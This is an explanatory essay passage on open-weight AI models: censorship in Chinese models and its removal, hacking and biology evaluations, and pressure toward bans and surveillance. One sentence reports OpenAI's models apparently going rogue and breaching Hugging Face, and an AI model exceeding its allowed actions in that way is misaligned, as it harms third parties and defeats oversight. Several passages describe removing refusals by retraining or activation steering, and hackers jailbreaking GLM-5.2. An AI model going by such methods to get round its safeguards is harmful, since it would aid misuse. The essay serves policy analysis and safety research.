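Someone who downloads a Chinese model avoids one layer of censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's official app has filters on the company's servers that interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as Taiwan. These filters don't come with the weights, but the effects of the developer's training do, and *R1dacted* (2025) describes DeepSeek's R1 model censoring itself when it runs locally. The amount of censorship varies even within one company. DeepSeek's V3 model gave the main type of censored reply to only 13% of 10,030 prompts that tended to set off censorship in R1.

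The suppressed facts are often still in the weights. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* selected questions that Qwen models often lied about and found that the same models sometimes answered them correctly. This makes it possible to undo much of the censorship without teaching the model Chinese history from scratch.

Perplexity removed Chinese censorship from DeepSeek's R1 by training it further. Its staff identified about 300 subjects that China censors, built software to recognise questions about them in several languages, and collected 40,000 user prompts that had drawn censored replies. They then trained R1 on factual answers, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The company tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, using human and AI judges, and reported that it reasoned as well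 as the original (Perplexity's *R1 1776*). Perplexity did not disclose where the factual answers came from, so users are relying on an American company's judgement of the facts.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) repeatedly got models to list subjects they wouldn't discuss, then checked whether the models really refused them. A smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, discussed sensitive Chinese subjects freely at 16 bits, but when compressed to 8 bits it refused ten groups of topics and would not explain what happened at Tiananmen Square. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service for developers had been running the compressed version. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

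A comment on *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, a forum post, suggests that the censorship may return because retraining changes each weight by less than the rounding during compression does. If retraining changes a weight from 0.30 to 0.32, and the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.3 and the change is lost. Consistent with this, Ko reports that the person who removed the refusals from Bolt found that only about half of the edit had survived in some parts of the compressed model. The problem is avoidable, but it affects people with modest hardware, who need compressed models and are least likely to know that a model has reverted.

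Other researchers have reduced a model's refusals without retraining it. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) compared a model's internal activity on questions it refused with its activity on questions it answered, then used the difference to adjust that activity as the model ran. In a Qwen model with 80 billion weights, refusals of 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics fell from 92% to 24%. The model still refused 99 of 100 harmful requests, but its score on engineering questions dropped from 77% to 68%. In a version with 4 billion weights, the method also reduced refusals of harmful requests, from 99% to 55%.

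When García-Ferrero and colleagues applied the same method in reverse to the large model, its refusals of questions about politics around the world rose from 25% to 72%, and its refusals of ordinary questions rose modestly. A ministry that hosts a downloaded model for its citizens could add censorship this way about as easily as outsiders can remove it.

### Answering is not the same as being right

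García-Ferrero and colleagues measured refusals rather than accuracy, which *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested on four models. Removing the part of the models' internal activity linked to political censorship gave accurate answers in three of them. In the fourth, a Qwen model, the censorship was tangled up with the model's factual knowledge.

Ko, who sits in Taiwan's parliament and teaches at National Taiwan University, tested another Qwen model before and after volunteers had removed its refusals. The original refused to discuss the 1989 crackdown in 23 of 27 answers, while the edited model never refused. But the edited model still agreed that "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China", with a probability between 77% and 98% depending on the language and script of the question. It also used Beijing's name for the events of 1989, a "political turmoil", as if it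 were the ordinary name.

The result for Nvidia's Bolt was stranger, because its developer is American and nobody had edited the model. Its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 91% when the sentence was written in the simplified characters of mainland China, but 6% when the same sentence was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Similar questions about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no such gap.

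The most likely explanation is the model's training text. In 740,000 web documents, Ko found that passages about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) use "censorship bias" for what a model absorbs from training on censored text. Removing a model's refusals doesn't change this bias.

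A user who knows about the slant can correct some of it. Ko gave the edited Qwen model a four-sentence instruction that included the statement that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state. Without the instruction, the model scored between −0.15 and +0.20 on a scale from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taipei's. With it, the model scored between +0.93 and +0.97. Ko adds that an instruction with the opposite message would presumably work too. Ko is a Taiwanese legislator and has a stake in which answers count as right, but the finding that one model gives opposite answers in two scripts doesn't depend on which answers are right.

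It is less clear whether censorship passes from one model to another. The American company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek's V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new one said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities" (Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). CTGT tested only one pair of models, using 152 pairs of prompts. In an older case, censorship did carry over. Rager and colleagues found that Meta's Llama discussed the subjects China censors, but that a version given further training by DeepSeek refused to. The subjects covered in the training material may explain the difference, since CTGT built its model for financial reasoning, but CTGT did not establish the cause.

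*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares ten models and finds that Chinese models refuse requests more often when the activity concerns China than when it concerns a foreign or fictional country. The gap appears even among open-weight models. Requests to mobilise people led to more refusals than requests for criticism, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Chinese internet censors treated social media posts in much the same way a decade earlier.

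Someone organising a march in Bangkok may find a Chinese model more helpful than an American one, because some American models often refused to criticise the Thai king. Someone organising in Chengdu may find a Chinese model less helpful, so the retrained versions matter most to her. Dissidents probably do best with a model from a country whose government has no quarrel with them, and open weights make it easier to choose one.

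### Activists with local models

Outcry takes retraining further than Perplexity did. Its developer describes finding where the model represents political radicalism and strengthening that representation without making the model more willing to help with violence (micahbornfree, in *Outcry*). The developer complains that safety training teaches commercial models to link radical politics with danger, so they refuse both. Outcry is not neutral either, but its users know it was made more radical.

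This account and Gladstein's account of the software activists have made both come from people who build or promote such tools. Neither shows that the tools have changed what any government can do. Better evidence may be hard to get, because a local model that works as intended leaves no record of who used it or for what.

Webster doubts that such tools worry Beijing much. Getting online in China and posting on the large platforms both involve identity checks and surveillance. A dissident could plan a protest with a private model, but the police could probably trace an attempt to reach large numbers of people.

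### Who supplies the next model

Most strong open models come from China. In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to AsiaOne. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights, and explains why it hasn't.

The Chinese government has two aims, which it calls development and security. Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 called for "open source and openness", and some observers took that as settled policy. Webster points out that Xi went on to call for security and "controllability", and that the government has paired the two aims for more than a decade without saying which comes first.

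Publishing weights serves the first aim well because it attracts talent and investors to Chinese startups and undercuts American rivals' prices. It also lets foreigners run Chinese models on their own hardware, which helps Chinese companies that can't buy enough chips to serve everyone themselves. Webster thinks a clampdown is unlikely to happen because of dissidents, and more plausible because of models that could help attack Chinese computer systems.

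The export controls that China drafted in October 2026 fit this reading. They exempt technology already made public through open-source releases, which nobody could take back anyway. They also promise simpler licensing for open-source exports, but officials can still refuse or delay a licence.

Washington is also uneasy about these models, for different reasons. AsiaOne reports that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese AI. Officials hope this would discourage use without a formal ban, though it is unclear whether the idea is gaining support. Two Republican committee chairmen have written to companies including Airbnb and DoorDash about their Chinese models. Meanwhile, a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. Thomson Reuters says it "substantially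 retrained" the Qwen model it uses.

A disclosure rule wouldn't apply to people running models at home, but it could still limit which models they can use. Few people can run the largest open models themselves, so most rely on companies to host them. If hosting Chinese models became embarrassing or legally risky, some American hosts would probably drop them. The largest ones would then be available mainly to organisations that can buy their own servers.

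American developers could fill part of the gap. AsiaOne lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam among the open-weight models made in the United States, and American open models are reportedly exempt from government review before release. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter* reports that Mark Zuckerberg presented Muse Glimmer alongside an essay warning that concentrated AI could leave individuals with less control and privacy. Zuckerberg said Meta would keep releasing open models, but both Meta and Nvidia could later decide to stop.

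If both countries stopped publishing strong models, existing copies would keep working, but ministries with contracts or their own developers would move on to newer models.

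## What does open release cost in misuse, and does misuse bring tighter control?

Washington and Beijing could both stop their companies from publishing strong models. The public would be most likely to accept this if criminals or terrorists had used an open model to hurt people. The evidence of such harm varies a lot by field. Open models have made it easier to produce sexual abuse imagery, and hackers have begun to use them, but the largest experiment on laboratory skills in biology found that AI had little effect.

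### Harm beyond what was already possible

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave this debate its main concept, marginal risk, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Marginal risk is the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with hosted models, search engines and other tools. To estimate it, an analyst has to describe a specific threat, work out how much of the harm would happen anyway and how well existing defences cope, and then look for evidence that open models add to the harm.

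Suppose that hackers would break into 100 companies a year without AI, 140 with hosted models, whose providers catch some of them, and 150 once open models are available as well. Open models then add 10 break-ins, not the full 50 that AI adds. If providers got better at catching hackers and the hosted figure fell to 110 while the total stayed at 150, open models would add 40, even though the models themselves had not changed. Better safeguards on hosted models therefore raise the marginal risk of publishing weights.

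Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and thought most of the studies too incomplete to show how much risk open models added. They provisionally judged the added risk low for finding software flaws, since defenders could use the same tools, but already considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. The judgement about sexual images has held up well. The one about software flaws may be out of date, because it was made in early 2024, when models were much worse at hacking.

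OpenAI used similar reasoning before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The tuned copy was still weaker than OpenAI's hosted model o3, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of other open models.

This kind of test can miss a large total increase in misuse when every developer uses it. If each new open model adds 5% to the number of break-ins, each release looks harmless compared with the last one, but ten releases add 63%.

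### How well open models hack

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones at hacking. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. A data analyst could do some of them, while eight usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as two hosted models released four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2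 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so they are easier to attack than a well-run company's systems. But AISI did not try hard to draw out the open models' full abilities, so they may be slightly more capable than the results suggest.

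Measuring the gap between open and hosted models in months can also mislead, because hosted models don't improve at a steady pace. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. If the gap had stayed at four to seven months, open models would have matched them between August and November, but AISI declined to predict that they would.

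An early test of the next strong open model suggested that the jump would take longer to copy. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated Kimi K3 in July. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. They also gave the models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. K3 never turned one into full control of the target, whereas the leading models did so with about 20.

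K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, so people can now download a model that can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network once it has a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions still have them. K3 is therefore more attractive to criminals, compared with the American models, than the test scores suggest.

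Using an open model can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

### Attacks traced to open and hosted models

It is harder to find proof that open models have caused real attacks. In June, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 past its safety controls (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions show interest, but they aren't evidence of an attack.

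The strongest evidence comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, which reported in August that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and for writing malicious software. OODA Loop's summary of the findings, *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, reports that the groups mainly used open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, and the groups might have stepped up their attacks even without AI. But if TeamT5 is right, a government is among the main beneficiaries of open weights in hacking.

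The best-documented cases of misuse involve hosted models, partly because a provider can examine its own records and publish what it finds. OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-sponsored group used Claude to automate much of a hacking campaign against about 30 targets. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the organisations affected. An attack using a downloaded model would leave the provider no such record, so a count of known cases probably understates the role of open models.

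Some misuse of hosted models is political. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to plan and document covert campaigns against dissidents, foreign officials and critics of the Communist Party, according to HEAL Security's *OpenAI Confirms that Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT to Launch Cyberattacks*. The public learned about these campaigns because the user had gone through a provider, though the user could still work on them there until OpenAI noticed.

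Google's security analysts have seen state and criminal hackers use AI more, including systems in which several AI agents carry out an intrusion together (Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). Some attacks involve no criminal. Palmer (2026), in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*, reported that OpenAI's models were behind the July breach of Hugging Face. Keeping the models' weights private did not prevent it.

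### Biology: a trial with 153 novices

The worst fear about open weights is that they will help somebody make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI gives beginners the necessary laboratory skills. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

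Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at keeping cells alive, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

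The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The results still make a very large effect on beginners unlikely, at least with those models. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it shows people what to do with their hands.

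The trial used hosted models, but the companies' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, were off, so participants got roughly the help they would get from a downloaded open model without its safeguards. If open models trail hosted ones in biology by about as much as they do in general, they reached the level of the trial's models around the end of 2025. Publishing models of that strength probably added little to what a beginner could do.

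This finding may not hold for the models of late 2026 or for people with training in biology, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. Trained people can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. But a real attack would be harder than the trial, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

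Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals fairly easily, but it can't recover knowledge the model never learned. A developer can therefore make an open model safer by removing dangerous material from its training text. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out material related to biological threats before training models with about 7 billion weights. The models still performed poorly on the missing subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens meant to teach it to them. That was over ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by other methods had withstood. The filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated subjects.

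Anthropic tried similar filtering in 2025 and cut a model's score above random guessing on dangerous weapons questions by a third. In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering worked better on larger models. The largest did about as well on medicine as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

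The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool, so an attacker who can find the right documents still gets help. Filtering also suits biology much better than hacking, because a model that understands software already knows much of what it needs to attack it. And filtering only protects people if the developers of the strongest open models, most of whom are Chinese, adopt it.

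Filtering training data can also remove political information. China's 2024 safety requirements already told providers not to train on information that the country's internet rules block. Perplexity could undo much of the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 because the facts were still mostly in the weights. If a developer had filtered them out thoroughly, retraining the model to restore them would be far more work. A user could still paste in an account of the 1989 crackdown and ask questions about it, just as an attacker could paste in a scientific paper, but she would first have to know that the model was missing something.

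### Sexual abuse imagery

The clearest damage from open models is AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity legally permitted to examine such material, assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), a news report. That is 40% more than the roughly 4,500 it counted in all of 2025. By early October, children's requests for help with fake sexual pictures of themselves had also passed the 2025 total.

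Video has grown even faster. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 3,443 AI-generated videos for 2025, up from 13 for 2024. Images and videos together totalled 15,036 over the two years, which implies that still images fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to fewer than 4,600 in 2025. The foundation's analysts think offenders may have switched from images to video. The charity adds that its counts depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so the 2026 rise partly reflects a low starting point. AI-generated images made up about 1% of all the abuse images it assessed in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

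The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who make child sexual abuse material with AI. The foundation's analysts have seen forums that ban members from using companies' cloud services because the companies might identify them. The foundation gives no percentage for the share of this material made with open models, but its description leaves little doubt that the share is large. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025), a review of the research, dates the big increase in this kind of misuse to the open image generators of 2021 and 2022.

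The marginal risk of open release is high here because the main alternative is a monitored service, which deters offenders. Like Gladstein's dissident, they value a model on their own computer because no company can see what they do with it. Any measure that let a company or a police force look into offenders' computers would also let it look into dissidents' computers.

Hosted services also enable misuse. The IWF found "companion" chatbot sites that generated criminal images during conversations, and some members of the public had reached them through advertisements on mainstream social media.

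### From an attack to a ban

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general argument that misuse could lead to state control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but one day somebody may draw a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary world in which anybody could make a nuclear weapon at home with simple materials. Persuasion and ordinary policing would not be enough there, because among billions of people a few would always want to use such a weapon.

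Bostrom thinks a society in this position might survive only by stopping people before they act. He sketches an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He presents this as a possibility to consider and acknowledges that a despot could use such a system to stay in power. His argument applies only if such a weapon is within reach, and the biology trial shows that beginners were nowhere near one in 2025. If a downloadable model changed that, voters themselves might demand the surveillance.

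The blogger Scott Alexander thinks a much smaller disaster would be enough to end open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he argues that societies hate preparing for a danger but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once it has struck. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open models, after which "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI".

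Alexander opposes trying to ban open weights beforehand. He argues that their supporters are strong and sincere, so people worried about AI safety would use up their influence on a fight they would lose. He would rather safety advocates save it for the danger of a superintelligent AI turning on humanity, because such an AI would give no warning first. He also values open weights, which he thinks could decide whether people enter an age of advanced AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", and he is willing to see whether defenders can cope.

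Alexander supports this patience by noting that the median biological attack by an individual or group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he thinks a small attack would alarm governments before a huge one became possible.

Alexander also raises the best objection to his own argument, which is that such attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may try one before AI makes them far more effective. Suppose the help that AI gives doubles every four months. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective would then take about nine doublings, or three years. If serious attempts happen once every five years on average, there is a 55% chance that none happens in those three years. Alexander replies that better tools would also bring more attempts. If attempts came once a year,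 the chance of seeing none in that time would fall to about 5%. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how often people try, which nobody can know in advance. He adds that hacking would probably alarm governments first.

In 2026 governments did not consistently follow the pattern Alexander expects. The June order that cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 came after reports of weaknesses, with no known attack. The Hugging Face breach was a real incident, but it involved a closed lab. The framework for reviewing new models that followed in August reportedly exempts American open-weight models. A government's response to an incident may depend on which companies are involved and how it regards them.

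### Controls that outlast the emergency

If Alexander is right, the rules would come at a bad time for the government's critics, because lawmakers in a panic rarely add protections. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The government later used one section of the act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. The public learned of this in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The emergency power had spread well beyond its purpose, though this example doesn't show that presidents used the records against their electoral opponents.

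A ban on open models would be hard to enforce without searching people's computers, because the copies people already had would keep working. Suppose a law made it a crime to keep a strong model without a licence, and ministries and banks got licences. Thousands of people would still have old copies, and the police would ignore most of them. But if the woman with the road contract had one, the mayor's friends in the police would have a lawful reason to take her laptop and the drafts on it.

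Chip controls like those Gomes proposes create similar opportunities for incumbents. If officials decided which large computing jobs could run, they would have a list of who was running what, and an opposition party that shared a server among its members would need the officials' permission. The incumbent's ministries would presumably have approval already.

Britain has already made it a crime to possess AI models designed to create child sexual abuse imagery. The offence, part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, was due to take effect on June 29, according to *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a note from YJLC, a legal centre for young people. The law is narrow and has a strong justification, since nobody has a legitimate use for a model designed for that purpose. The limit to models designed for it matters, because a law against any model able to produce such images would cover most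 general image generators and make criminals of many people who had done nothing wrong.

Messaging raises the same problem. The IWF wants platforms to block abuse imagery before people upload it to encrypted services, and says they can do this while preserving privacy. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by a group of leading security researchers, argues that software that checks people's phones for one kind of content can be extended to others, including political material. The disagreement is about whether a government would keep to the original purpose, which depends on the courts and the press as much as on the software.

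Gatekeepers can fairly reply that a government can abuse almost any law, including those against fraud and defamation. But some controls are easier to abuse than others. A government would find it harder to single out a critic under a rule about how people use a model than under one about owning it. Published thresholds, an expiry date and an appeal to a judge would also make abuse harder.

### Hardening the targets

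Another response to misuse is to strengthen defences. A hospital that repairs a flaw in its software is protected from attacks on that flaw, whether the attacker uses a hosted, open or stolen model, and the government needs no list of who owns a model. AISI sees the lag between hosted and open models as time for this work. Defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences.

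A large technology company can repair its systems in four to seven months, but a town council with one part-time technician may not even hear about the flaw in that time. Governments that want to rely on this approach will probably have to pay for much of the work, or at least give smaller organisations access to the strongest models and to people who know how to use them.

Some defences can be strengthened in biology too. Seger suggests controlling the machines that synthesise DNA, which would hinder an attacker whether the instructions came from an open model, a hosted one or a textbook. But a vaccine campaign takes years, as Amodei points out, so mistakes do far more harm than in computing. The case for holding back a model, or filtering its training data, is strongest in biology.

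Hardening doesn't help a child whose photograph someone has already used to make an abuse image. Governments can fund the removal of such images, prosecute the people who make them and punish companies that advertise the tools. These measures target what people do and don't require a general ban on open models.
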